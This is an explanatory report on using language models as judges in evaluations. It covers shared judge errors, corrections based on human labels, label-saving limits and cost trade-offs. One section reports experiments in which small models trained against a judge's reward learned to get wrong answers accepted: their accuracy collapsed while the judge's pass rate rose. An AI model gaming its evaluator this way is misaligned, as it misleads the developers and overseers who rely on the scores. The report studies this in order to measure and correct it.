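independent ones. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would hardly ever have been. The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone beat the panel by 6.5 points. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that the majority did not choose. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reaches a similar result with ten open-weight judges of preferred and rejected responses, which were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

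Even a judge with a different design may make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted grade instead of writing text. In the cases where Jev was most confident in a wrong grade, three ordinary language models gave the same wrong grade 96% of the time, whereas unrelated errors would have matched about 50% of the time. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated these errors. Most of the judges graded more harshly than the human raters on most of the rating scales, and this shared harshness may explain some of the matches.

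Kim and colleagues' data suggest that a weaker judge from another family may share fewer mistakes with a strong system, although it also makes more mistakes of its own. On the leaderboard with 71 models, two models' agreement on wrong answers was 2.2 percentage points higher if they came from the same company, and 5.5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy. On the larger leaderboard, family mattered more. Coming from the same company added 6.6 points and sharing the same basic design another 7.6, while accuracy added only 1.4.

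No study covered here directly compares a strong judge related to one of the systems it grades with a weak, unrelated judge, using human labels as the reference. An evaluator can do this on a small scale by having both judges grade some answers with known labels and comparing each judge's false positive rates across systems. Overall accuracy would hide differences in these rates between systems, which can distort the ranking.

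### When a model trains against its judge

When a developer uses a judge's verdicts as a reward in training, the model has thousands of chances to learn what the judge accepts, so the judge's false positive rate can rise as training continues. A finished system that is graded once has no such chance, though the judge may still happen to accept some of its wrong answers.

Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K problems. The reward was the judge's confidence that the final answer was correct, and the judge saw no reference answer. Average accuracy on new problems rose by no more than 4 points in any of the 12 combinations of model and judge. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. With the weakest OLMo 2 judge (1 billion parameters), the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% over 150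 training steps, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 62% to 100%.

Before training, a Qwen2.5 judge with 3 billion parameters passed 26.5% of the smaller model's wrong answers, and late in training it passed 86%. Suppose a model is right 25% of the time and the judge passes 80% of its correct answers throughout. By the observed-score formula, this change would raise the model's score from about 40% to 85%, even though it gave no more correct answers.

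Most of the accepted mistakes were ordinary wrong solutions written with confidence. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The 1.5-billion-parameter model worked out each number correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41. A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

Wang also repeated the training with the true answers as the reward. The larger model's accuracy then rose by 5.4 points, so its earlier lack of progress was due to the judge. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it might not have improved much with any reward in such a short run.

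Wang mainly tested whether the damage depends on the judge's own ability or on its lead over the model in training. The evidence favours ability as the explanation for the extent of the damage. Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers at the start accepted fewer wrong ones at the end, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation for the judge's lead was −0.30, which could easily be chance. Wang also chose two comparisons in advance to test speed. In both, the judge with the larger lead failed sooner, about 3.5 times sooner in one of them, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the lead protected it. But 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

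They also provide little evidence about judges that are much weaker than the model in training. Only one judge was smaller than its model, and it solved 58.5% of the problems compared with the model's 61%. Wang cites a study by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) that trained a model against a weaker judge and found that weakening the judge further made the model exploit it sooner. The cause could be the judge's lower ability, the wider gap between judge and model, or both, since weakening the judge changes both.

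Among the judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the Qwen judge was the hardest to fool, even though both models in training were also Qwen models and research on bias might suggest that it would favor them. Late in training, it accepted 37% of the smaller model's wrong answers of a kind it would once have rejected, compared with 67% for the Llama judge and 85% for the OLMo judge. The Qwen judge was also the best of the three at the start, so its ability seems to have mattered more than the family connection.

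Changing the judge after training can expose much of the problem. Wang took wrong answers that the Qwen judges had accepted and gave them to a Llama judge that had not been used in those training runs. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge had almost no extra success with Llama, while those that had fooled the two stronger ones had some, though much less than with the original judges. A developer who repeatedly compares versions of a system with one judge and keeps the highest scorer applies a milder form of the same pressure, because a version can win by being more persuasive. The final comparison should therefore use a judge that was not used to choose or train the system.

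## Can a few human labels correct a weak judge?

If an evaluator knows how often a judge passes correct answers and how often it passes wrong ones, simple algebra turns the observed score back into the true one. The observed pass rate is a mixture of the two, so rearranging its formula gives

estimated accuracy = (observed pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers, 30% of wrong ones and 60% of a system's answers overall. The system's accuracy is then (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%. Epidemiologists have used the same correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

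The evaluator has to estimate TPR and FPR from answers that people have labelled, and dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies any error. The table shows the effect of a rising false positive rate when the judge passes 90% of correct answers, assuming that the system is right half the time, people have labelled 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, and the judge has graded an unlimited number of others.

| False positive rate | Observed pass rate | Change in the estimate per point of observed pass rate | 95% margin of error |
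|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 1.7 points | ±9 points |
| 60% | 75% | 3.3 points | ±19 points |
| 80% | 85% | 10 points | ±49 points |
| 90% | 90% | No estimate | No estimate |

In the last row, the judge passes correct and wrong answers equally often, so the formula divides by zero.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to calculate a confidence interval for the corrected score. Apart from small adjustments for small samples, they use

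variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here p is the observed pass rate over n answers, a is the estimated accuracy, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers that people have labelled. More judge grades shrink only the first term, because the other two depend on the number of human labels. In simulations with 1,000 answers and 200 labels, these intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost never did.

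Those 200 labels could have been used to estimate the accuracy directly, without any judge. For a system that is right half the time, a random sample of 200 gives a margin of about 7 points, which is smaller than the margin in every row of the table. Lee and colleagues calculate that a corrected judge that is equally good at recognising correct and wrong answers has to be right more than about 85% of the time to do better than the labels alone, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, which is an easier test for judges.

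### Subtracting the average error

In the other standard method, the judge grades every answer, people label a random sample, and the evaluator subtracts the judge's average error on the sample from its overall score. This method does not need the two rates. Suppose a judge passes 85% of 10,000 answers. On a random sample of 200, it passes 86% and people pass 79%. The judge's pass rate is seven points too high on the sample, so the corrected score is 78%.

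The same calculation can start from the human score of 79%. The judge gave the sample one point more than it gave the answers as a whole, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than average, so the evaluator takes a point off. If the judge is poor, this is weak evidence, and the evaluator should take off less. Prediction-powered inference, a general technique for combining a few reliable measurements with many cheap predictions, does this with a weight λ:

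estimate = human score on the sample + λ × (judge's score on all answers − judge's score on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives 78%, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. Any fixed λ gives the right answer on average, so the evaluator can choose the one with the least random error. With unlimited judge grades and n human labels, the variance of the estimate is

[V(human) + λ² × V(judge) − 2λC] / n

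where V(human) and V(judge) are the variances of the individual grades and C is their covariance. The best λ is C / V(judge), which reduces the variance to V(human) × (1 − r²) / n, where r is the correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones. Human labels alone give V(human) / n. The judge therefore multiplies the value of each label by

1 / (1 − r²)

If the judge's grades have a correlation of 0.5 with human labels, the gain is 1.33, meaning that 100 human labels combined with the judge's grades give as precise an estimate as 133 human labels alone. The gain is 1.96 at a correlation of 0.7 and 5.3 at 0.9. If a system is right 80% of the time, a judge that passes 96% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones has a correlation of about 0.62. The gain is then 1.6, and more judge grades cannot raise it.

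*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples this method has a smaller random error than the inverted formula. For the first three judges in the table, 200 labels and the best λ give margins of 5.5, 6.5 and 6.9 points. The 6.9-point margin is about the same as the margin from the labels alone, because the best λ falls towards zero as the judge's grades become uninformative.

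### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, ask how much a judge can reduce the need for human labels when the system it grades is better than the judge. They prove that, for pass-or-fail grades, an unbiased method that uses only the grades, not the content of the questions, can increase the effective number of human labels by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human labels. They also show how large r can be.

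Their condition compares the system's accuracy with the judge's agreement rate, which is the share of the system's answers on which the judge's verdict is right. If

0.5 ≤ agreement rate ≤ accuracy

then r² is at most 0.5 and the gain is at most 2. However many answers the judge grades, 100 human labels can do the work of no more than 200.

The proof holds the accuracy and the agreement rate fixed and varies the kind of mistake the judge makes. Calculus shows that r² is largest when the judge passes either every wrong answer or none. If it passes every wrong answer, r² is at most 1/9, so the gain is at most 1.125. The limit of 2 comes from the other case, where the judge's only mistakes are failing correct answers.

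For that judge, let w be the share of the system's answers that are wrong and e the share of the judge's verdicts that are wrong. The theorem's condition means that e is at least as large as w. Every answer the judge passes is correct, so the only uncertainty is about the answers it fails. These make up a share w + e of all the answers, and e / (w + e) of them are correct. The share of the variance that the judge's grades leave unexplained is

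1 − r² = e / [(w + e)(1 − w)]

Since e is at least w, e / (w + e) is at least one half, and dividing it by 1 − w cannot make it smaller. At least half of the variance therefore remains, so r² cannot exceed 0.5. By the same formula, the gain is at most twice the system's accuracy, or 1.8 for a system that is right 90% of the time.

A judge with a high agreement rate may still not reduce the number of human labels needed. If a system is right 90% of the time and a judge marks a random 90% of its answers as correct, the judge is right 82% of the time and its average error is zero. But r is also zero, so the judge saves no labels.

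A judge can give more information by reporting a probability that the answer is correct. For such grades, Dorner and colleagues prove the same limit of 2, but only for prediction-powered inference, not for every unbiased method. They also redefine agreement as the average probability that the grades assign to the true verdict, after recalibrating the grades so that, for example, 70% of the answers graded 0.7 are correct. The limit holds if this agreement is no higher than the system's accuracy.

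In their experiments, the gains were often well below 2. On MMLU, the judges were GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Each answered the questions itself and marked a system's answer correct if the judge had chosen the same option. The gain exceeded 2 only when a leading model graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, the researchers compared GPT-4's preferences with those of experts for answers from six chatbots. The gain came close to 2 for some chatbots but never reached it, although GPT-4 was the strongest of the six.

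With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge on MMLU, using its probabilities increased the gain, but the gain stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the slightly weaker GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It was just above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge. The researchers also calculated the gain separately for MMLU's 57 subjects, since a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the gain was below 2 in every subject.

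### Does a reference answer lift the limit?

The theorem's condition is about how well the judge grades, and a judge can grade much better than it solves problems. Given a reference answer, even a small judge can check short answers almost as well as a person, so its agreement rate may be far above the system's accuracy. Dorner and colleagues extend the theorem to such judges. If the judge makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the system, where ε is between 0 and 1, the gain is at most 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system can at best quadruple the value of the labels.

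Claude Fable 5 was right 55.5% of the time on Humanity's Last Exam. For a system with that accuracy, a judge that has reference answers and grades 97% of both correct and wrong answers correctly gives a gain of about 8.5. For a system that is right 97% of the time, the same judge gives a gain of only 1.9, because it makes as many mistakes as the system and the original limit applies again. Reference answers therefore save the most labels on tests where the system makes many mistakes. They also make human labelling faster, so needing fewer labels saves less time. A labeller who relies on a wrong reference will also repeat the judge's mistake.

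The theorem's condition is a crude measure of a judge's ability when the system being graded is usually wrong. If a system had 40% accuracy, about the average in LALA, a judge that marked every answer wrong would be right 60% of the time. The theorem's limit would not apply to that judge, even though its grades would be useless.

### A score or a ranking?

The theorem limits how precisely an evaluator can estimate one system's score. Ranking several systems correctly may take fewer labels, or none. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that answered 60% of MMLU questions correctly and picked a random wrong option for the rest. It ranked ten leading models almost perfectly, because its mistakes affected them all in much the same way. Llama 3 70B answered 79% of the questions correctly but ranked the same ten models in a very different order.

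Without labels, an evaluator cannot tell which kind of judge they have. Even a judge that grades 99% of each system's answers correctly could score one system a percentage point too high and another a point too low, so its ranking is certain to be right only for systems more than two points apart.

An evaluator comparing two systems can have people grade both systems' answers to the same questions, then use those grades to correct the difference between the judge's scores. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that the share of labels saved is then about r², where r is the correlation between the judge's score differences and the human ones. The factor-of-two limit does not directly apply here, because it concerns the correlation for a single system's grades. Dorner and colleagues add that choosing the best λ separately for each pair of systems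 can produce a circular ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

Gao and colleagues tested their approach on six sets of machine translations. The 95% confidence intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, a language-model judge, contained the true difference between two systems about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time. The variance of the corrected difference was on average 11% to 167% higher, depending on the dataset, when the two systems translated different texts instead of the same ones.

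Collecting more comparisons from the judge is no substitute for labels. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied judges that favour elaborate answers. In the usual statistical model, the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends on

quality of A − quality of B + c × (elaboration of A − elaboration of B)

where c is the strength of the bias. If the quality of every elaborate answer goes up by one unit and c goes down by one, the model's predictions stay exactly the same. No number of comparisons can therefore show whether the elaborate answers are better or the judge merely likes them. An evaluator can find out by labelling a few answers, or by showing the judge the same content in a plain and an elaborate version.

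Xu and colleagues also tried correcting 15 judges on answers whose elaboration had nothing to do with their quality. The correction raised the share of the five best answers out of 30 that five cheap judges found by 20 to 32 percentage points. It did not help the strongest judges, which elaboration had biased little in the first place.

Agreement among several judges cannot replace human labels either. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same verdict, that verdict was wrong 9.1% of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

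### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

Dorner and colleagues' limit applies to unbiased methods. A method that accepts a little bias may reduce random error further. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. They use the human labels to set a plausible range for each of the judge's two rates. For example, if the judge passed 18 of the 20 answers that people marked correct, their standard setting gives a range of about 78% to 94% for its true positive rate. They then search for the accuracy and the two rates that make all the human and judge grades most likely, keeping each rate within its range.

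With few labels, the ranges keep the estimate from drifting to implausible values, and they narrow as labels accumulate. If an evaluator instead fixed the true and false positive rates at wrong values, the estimate would stay biased however much data came in. For a system that is right 95% of the time, an error in the assumed true positive rate shifts the estimate about 19 times as much as an equal error in the false positive rate, because there are 19 times as many correct answers as wrong ones.

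Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and on unsafe chatbot responses. It reduced the mean squared error, which combines bias and random error, by up to about 9% compared with methods such as prediction-powered inference. A 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more labels. When they grouped the answers by the judge's confidence and estimated the rates separately for each group, the reduction reached about 30%, equivalent to roughly 40% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. In both main experiments the judge was much larger than the system, so the results are only indirect evidence about weaker judges. The researchers also used the same labels both to set the ranges and to estimate the accuracy, which their theory does not cover.

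### Can the judge replace a human annotator?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) instead tests whether a judge is good enough to use in place of another person. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test then leaves out one person at a time and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that person agrees better with the rest of the group. Ties count for both.

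The judge beats a person if its share of wins and ties is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people, after a correction for multiple tests.

Six models were tested on ten datasets. With simple instructions, at least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench and SummEval, a set of graded summaries. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o agreed with the experts' majority verdict 68% of the time, more than any other model, but it did not beat any of the three experts. Adding four examples to the instructions let two models, including the cheap GPT-4o-mini, pass on SummEval.

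An allowance of 0.2 is generous, since a judge can pass while doing noticeably worse than the experts. The test also pools all the items, so a judge could pass and still favour one system over another. A judge is less likely to pass when the people disagree, because it has no clear group view to match.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to data in which different people labelled different items. It replaces one human label per item with the judge's and checks whether agreement within the group falls. About 100 items are often enough for the test. Models passed it in about half of the real cases. Neither test would work on LALA's human scores, because only one person graded each answer.

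### Labels from older systems

Human labels are expensive, so an evaluator may want to collect them once and reuse them for each new system. Subtracting the judge's average error on the first system from later scores doesn't work, even if the judge always accepts the same shares of correct and incorrect answers, because the error also depends on the system's accuracy. A judge that accepts 96% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones scores a system with 80% accuracy 4.8 points too high, but one with 90% accuracy only 0.4 points too high. Subtracting 4.8 points from the second system's score would give 85.6% instead of 90%.

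For the second system, the inverted formula gives (0.904 − 0.40) / 0.56, or 90%, which is correct. Lee and colleagues recommend the formula for this reason, but it works only if the judge's rates are the same for both systems, and they often differ. One of Zhou and colleagues' judges passed 32% of a weak model's wrong answers and 83% of a strong model's. Suppose a judge with those rates also passes 95% of correct answers from both models. If the strong model is right 80% of the time, its observed score is 92.6%. Correcting this with the weak model's rates gives (0.926 − 0.32) / 0.63, or 96%, which is further from the true 80% than the raw score.

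Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which correction increased a judge's error, using the biology questions in MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. After correction with the inverted formula and labels for only one system's answers, Gemma's estimated accuracy was 33 points lower than Qwen's, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge's true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by 38 points for Qwen's answers but by only 9 for Gemma's.

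With labels for each system, prediction-powered inference put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 or 15 points, three times the true gap. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's two rates separately for each system before reusing any labels. This check can still miss a problem. On maths questions, the two systems were almost equally accurate and the rates showed no clear difference between them, but the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind.

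### Labels cannot repair a bad question

All these methods adjust the judge's grades towards the human ones. If a rewrite has changed the question and the human graders use the old answer key, they will make the same mistake as the judge. In the muffin problem that no longer says Ana is a member, both would mark the correct answer, $18, as wrong. More labels would narrow the margin of error without correcting the score.

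If the labellers ignored the key and accepted $18, the grade would be fair, but the question would still test something different from the original. Changing the grading also wouldn't make up for a hint that made a question too easy. The labellers therefore need to compare each variant with its original before they grade the answer. If 4.5% of the variants are invalid, a random sample of 200 should contain about nine, enough to estimate roughly how many are in the full set.

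## When is the cheaper model worth it?

Some of an evaluation's costs are one-off, and others grow with every system tested. Experts write the questions, reference answers and rubrics once, and the rewriter writes each variant once. Every system then answers every variant, and the judge grades every answer. The total cost is

F + V × (w + c) + V × S × (a + k × g)

Here F is the cost of the questions and rubrics, V is the number of variants, and w and c are the costs of writing and checking one variant. S is the number of systems, a is the cost of one answer, g is the cost of grading an answer once, and k is the number of times the judge grades each answer.

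LALA had 2,131 variants and 17 systems, so each judge had 36,227 answers to grade. An extra cent per variant would have cost about $21 in total, while an extra cent per grading would have cost about $362 for each judge.

### A price for LALA

In OpenAI's autumn 2026 price list, GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model, costs 100 times as much as GPT-6 Luna, a small model. The table assumes that the rewriter reads 300 tokens and writes 200 for each variant, and that the judge reads 1,500 tokens and writes 500 for each answer. These token counts are illustrative and don't come from LALA.

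| | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens read / written | $0.10 / $0.50 | $10 / $50 |
| Writing 2,131 variants | $0.28 | $28 |
| Grading 36,227 answers | $14 | $1,449 |
| Grading them if the judge writes 5,000 tokens each time | $96 | $9,600 |

A judge that reasons at length can therefore cost more than six times as much as one that replies briefly. Prices also change quickly. Under the third row's assumptions, LALA's stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, would have cost $815 at the old price listed in *Sol now costs over 20% less* and $580 at the promotional price that ran until 30 November 2026. OpenAI also takes 30% off some models' prices for requests that can take up to two hours, and 40% off for those that can take up to eight hours.

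Human graders cost far more than either judge. If a grader earns $50 an hour and spends three minutes on each answer, a grade costs $2.50, and grading all 36,227 answers would cost about $90,000. Comparing every variant with its original by hand at the same rate, at a minute each, would cost about $1,800, more than the frontier judge costs.

### What evaluators have paid

Judging a model's output can cost more than producing it. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test in which models converted database code from Oracle's format to PostgreSQL's. The 1,802 calls to the judges cost more than twice as much as converting the same files. An evaluator who budgets only for the systems' answers could therefore run badly short of money.

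Much of the saving from a cheaper model can come from skipping human checks, as it does with SAGE, the small rewriter and verifier trained on human labels. Li and colleagues spent about $284 on experiments that produced 16,800 variants, or less than 2 cents each. Human annotation of HellaSwag-Pro cost about $7,064 for 11,200 accepted variants, or 63 cents each. But about 13% of SAGE's variants were invalid in a hand-checked sample, which implies roughly 2,250 of the 16,800. Finding them would mean checking the full set. At the rate paid for HellaSwag-Pro, about 29 cents per variant checked, this would add $4,900 and bring the cost of each valid variant to about 36 cents, still about 43% less than for HellaSwag-Pro.

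Both figures compare SAGE with human annotation. Prompting a large model may cost little more than training a small one, since GPT-6 Astra could write a variant for about 1.3 cents under the assumptions above. Training a small rewriter to save money is therefore worthwhile only for a very large number of variants.

### Four ways to spend $1,400

Suppose an evaluator has run LALA with GPT-6 Luna as both rewriter and judge and has about $1,400 more to spend, roughly the price difference between the two judges. Suppose also that each system's answer costs 2 cents on average.

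| Improvement | What the money buys | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger rewriter | 2,131 new variants for $28, plus about $740 for new answers and grades | Faulty questions |
| Stronger judge | One grading of all 36,227 answers | Wrong verdicts |
| More variants | About 4,000 more, for a total of about 28 per question | The effect of wording on the score |
| More human labels | About 560 graded answers | Uncertainty about the judge's bias |

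The stronger rewriter is the best purchase, even though no study covered here shows how much it would reduce errors. One faulty variant spoils 17 answers, and neither a better judge nor more labels can repair the question. About $630 would remain after paying for the new variants, answers and grades. GPT-6 Astra could compare every variant with its original for about $85 of that. A person could check 200 random variants for about $170 to estimate how many faults remained.

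Whether to buy the stronger judge depends on the task. The stronger judge ranked LALA's systems much more accurately, but on the Taiwanese exam questions an expensive judge gave nearly the same marks as a cheap one. An evaluator can check this by having both judges grade the same 500 answers, which costs about $20 with GPT-6 Astra. If the judges disagree often, or more often about some systems than others, people should grade the disputed answers to see which judge is right. If they agree, the stronger judge is probably a waste of money, although both may be making the same mistakes.

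Additional variants soon stop helping. If B is the standard deviation of a system's scores across questions, W is the standard deviation across wordings of the same question, and there are Q questions with k wordings each, the variance of the system's average score is

B² / Q + W² / (Q × k)

More wordings reduce only the second term. With 222 questions, a B of 40 percentage points and a W of 25, the 95% margin of error is 6.2 points with one wording per question, 5.4 with ten and 5.3 with 28. Adding 222 new questions and using five wordings of each of the 444 would reduce the margin to 3.9 points, with the same number of answers to grade as ten wordings of the original 222. If the evaluator cares only about the original 222 questions, B no longer matters, and going from ten wordings to 28 reduces the margin from about 1.0 point to 0.6.

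Human labels are most useful when concentrated on a few systems. For a system that is right half the time, 560 pass-or-fail labels give a margin of about 4 points. Splitting them among 17 systems leaves 33 labels each and widens the margin to 17 points. Combining the labels with the judge's grades helps, but when the system is better than its judge, it may help no more than doubling the number of labels would. An evaluator choosing between two leading systems should therefore spend nearly all the labels on those two.

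### Grading the same answer again

Another option is to have the judge grade each answer several times and average the results. If the judge's grades are wrong by b on average and vary randomly around that average with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error after k gradings is

b² + σ² / k

Averaging repeated gradings reduces only the random part of a judge's error. In Lin's exam study, GPT-5.6 Luna's grades for the same answer had a standard deviation of 0.080 of full marks at low reasoning effort and 0.038 at high effort. If the low-effort judge also grades 0.10 too high on average, its typical error (the square root of the formula) is 0.128 after one grading and 0.106 after five, and it never falls below 0.10. Five gradings cost five times as much as one and reduce the typical error by about a sixth.

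Most scores are averages over many questions, which cancels much of the random error without repeated grading. Lin found that repeated grading added nothing measurable. It is more useful when a single verdict matters. One judge tested by Grynets and colleagues changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at a temperature of 0, the setting meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible.

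A panel of different judges can reduce bias as well as random error if the judges have different biases. In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed replacing one large judge with a "jury" of smaller models from different companies. Later evidence has been less encouraging. Kohli found that nine judges were about as useful as two independent ones. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch took the middle verdict of several judges and never found it significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

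An evaluator without human labels doesn't know which judge is best. Lin found that panels of two judges were as reliable as panels of six, and concluded that a larger panel mainly protects against picking a bad judge by chance. A few dozen human labels may protect better, because they can also reveal mistakes that all the judges share.

### Sending doubtful answers to a stronger judge

In a cascade, a cheap judge grades every answer and reports its confidence. If that falls below a threshold, a stronger judge regrades the answer. If GPT-6 Luna graded all of LALA's answers and sent a fifth of them to GPT-6 Astra, grading would cost about $304 instead of $1,449.

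The threshold determines how much the cascade saves and how many mistakes it lets through. *Trust or Escalate*, a 2025 paper by Jung, Brahman and Choi that Rao and Callison-Burch cite, sets it with a sample of human-labelled answers so that the final verdicts agree with people at a guaranteed rate. A threshold set this way is reliable only if later answers resemble the sample. A stronger system's mistakes are harder to spot, so a threshold chosen on an older system's answers may let too many of them through.

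Compared with using the stronger judge for everything, a cascade changes accuracy by

share of answers kept by the cheap judge that only it grades correctly − share kept that only the stronger judge would have graded correctly

A cascade can therefore beat the stronger judge only if the cheap one is sometimes right, and confident, where the stronger one is wrong.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with Jev, the model that returns probabilities instead of text. They used 5,003 verdicts on material that people had already graded, including chemistry answers, essays and chatbot replies. Jev graded everything for about 6 cents. GPT-5.6 Luna cost 29 times as much, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 66 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 325 times. In 27 comparisons with these three judges, Jev was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four.

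Cascades from Jev to the other judges saved money but added little accuracy. On seven of the nine sets of material, a cascade could match the best of the three language models for less than half its cost. But when the researchers chose thresholds on one half of the data and tested them on the other, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 1.5 percentage points on average, and cascades did worse than that judge on six of the nine sets. Accuracy improved little because the judges made too many of the same mistakes. On each set graded on a scale, the best cascade kept no more than 14 verdicts that Jev got right and the other judge got wrong. Using more expensive models as the second judge made little difference.

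On the essays, Jev's confidence also separated right verdicts from wrong ones no better than chance. Matching the best language model therefore meant sending that model nearly everything, at 99.8% of the cost of using it alone. LALA's vinyl-record answer shows the same danger, because a cascade would never have passed it to Sol if Qwen had been confident in the full marks it gave.

The cheaper judge can also be more accurate. The Decider, a similar model with open weights from the company Perplexity, exactly matched 51.0% of human essay grades, compared with 29.8% for Gemini, the best of the three language models. Human raters matched one another 51.4% of the time. Sending the essays that the Decider graded with low confidence to a more expensive judge gave worse results than using the Decider's best version alone. Part of the Decider's lead may come from rounding, because nearly half of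 the human grades fell exactly between two levels and the researchers rounded them up, which puts a harsh judge at a disadvantage. Even so, evaluators should measure a judge's accuracy before assuming that the more expensive one should decide the final grade.

### When false alarms cost more than the judge

Judges also monitor products after release. Nearly every response is acceptable at that stage, and staff read the ones the judge flags. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are bad, and a judge flags 95% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones. It flags 95 bad responses and 999 good ones, so more than nine in ten flags are false alarms.

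Having a person read all 1,094 flagged responses, at two minutes each and $50 an hour, costs about $1,800. GPT-6 Astra could recheck them for $44, compared with about $4,000 to grade all 100,000 responses. Rechecking flags is a good use of a strong judge, although it will not find the five failures that the cheap judge missed.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at MagicSchool, whose AI tools serve teachers and pupils. Over six months, the company's judges carried out 2.5 million checks and reported 140,000 failures. A second judge did not confirm 94% of those failures. The paper does not give staff hours, but if each flag took two minutes to read, reading them all would take about 4,700 hours. Changes to a judge also caused false alarms. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy check, the check's pass rate fell from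 97% to 11% in a day, and staff had to investigate before they could rule out a real problem.

The team changed 21 of its checks. It rewrote their rubrics to fail responses only for clear and serious problems, and chose a judge for each check from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. For 16 of the checks, it also flagged a response only if the judge failed it in all of three to five runs. The runs stopped as soon as one passed the response, so most responses needed only about one call.

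An alternative to averaging the judge's runs is to count a failure only when every run flags it. If a judge has a 20% chance of flagging a particular good response, three independent runs will all flag it only 0.8% of the time. But if the judge misreads the response the same way every time, the false alarm remains. The rule also misses some real failures, since all three runs will flag a failure only 73% of the time if each run has a 90% chance of flagging it.

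On 2,482 artificial test cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88. The number that reviewers confirmed as real rose from 24 to 43, which raised precision from 0.6% to 48.9%. The new checks also caught all 570 responses that the team had collected as blatant failures. But the team chose the settings using the same 2,482 cases, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. Neither group of tests shows how many moderate failures the stricter rules miss.

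The team's records suggest that the improvement came mainly from rewriting the rubrics, though no experiment changed the judge alone. Repeated judging was probably not the main reason. With the rubrics unchanged, judging three times instead of once reduced flags on three checks by only about 40% on average. Since 99.4% of the original flags across all the checks were false, most of the remaining flags were probably the same misreading repeated three times. The reading-level check still uses a single run, yet its flags fell from 11.28% of cases to none after the team changed both the rubric and the judge. Rewriting a rubric is also a one-off cost, while a more expensive judge adds to the cost of every response.

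### Which uses tolerate a weak judge?

A stronger judge is worth buying if

share of verdicts it corrects × cost of a wrong verdict > extra cost per grading

In the LALA example, the stronger judge costs about 4 cents more per verdict. If it corrects one verdict in ten, it pays for itself when a wrong verdict costs more than about 40 cents. The cost of a wrong verdict depends on how people use the result.

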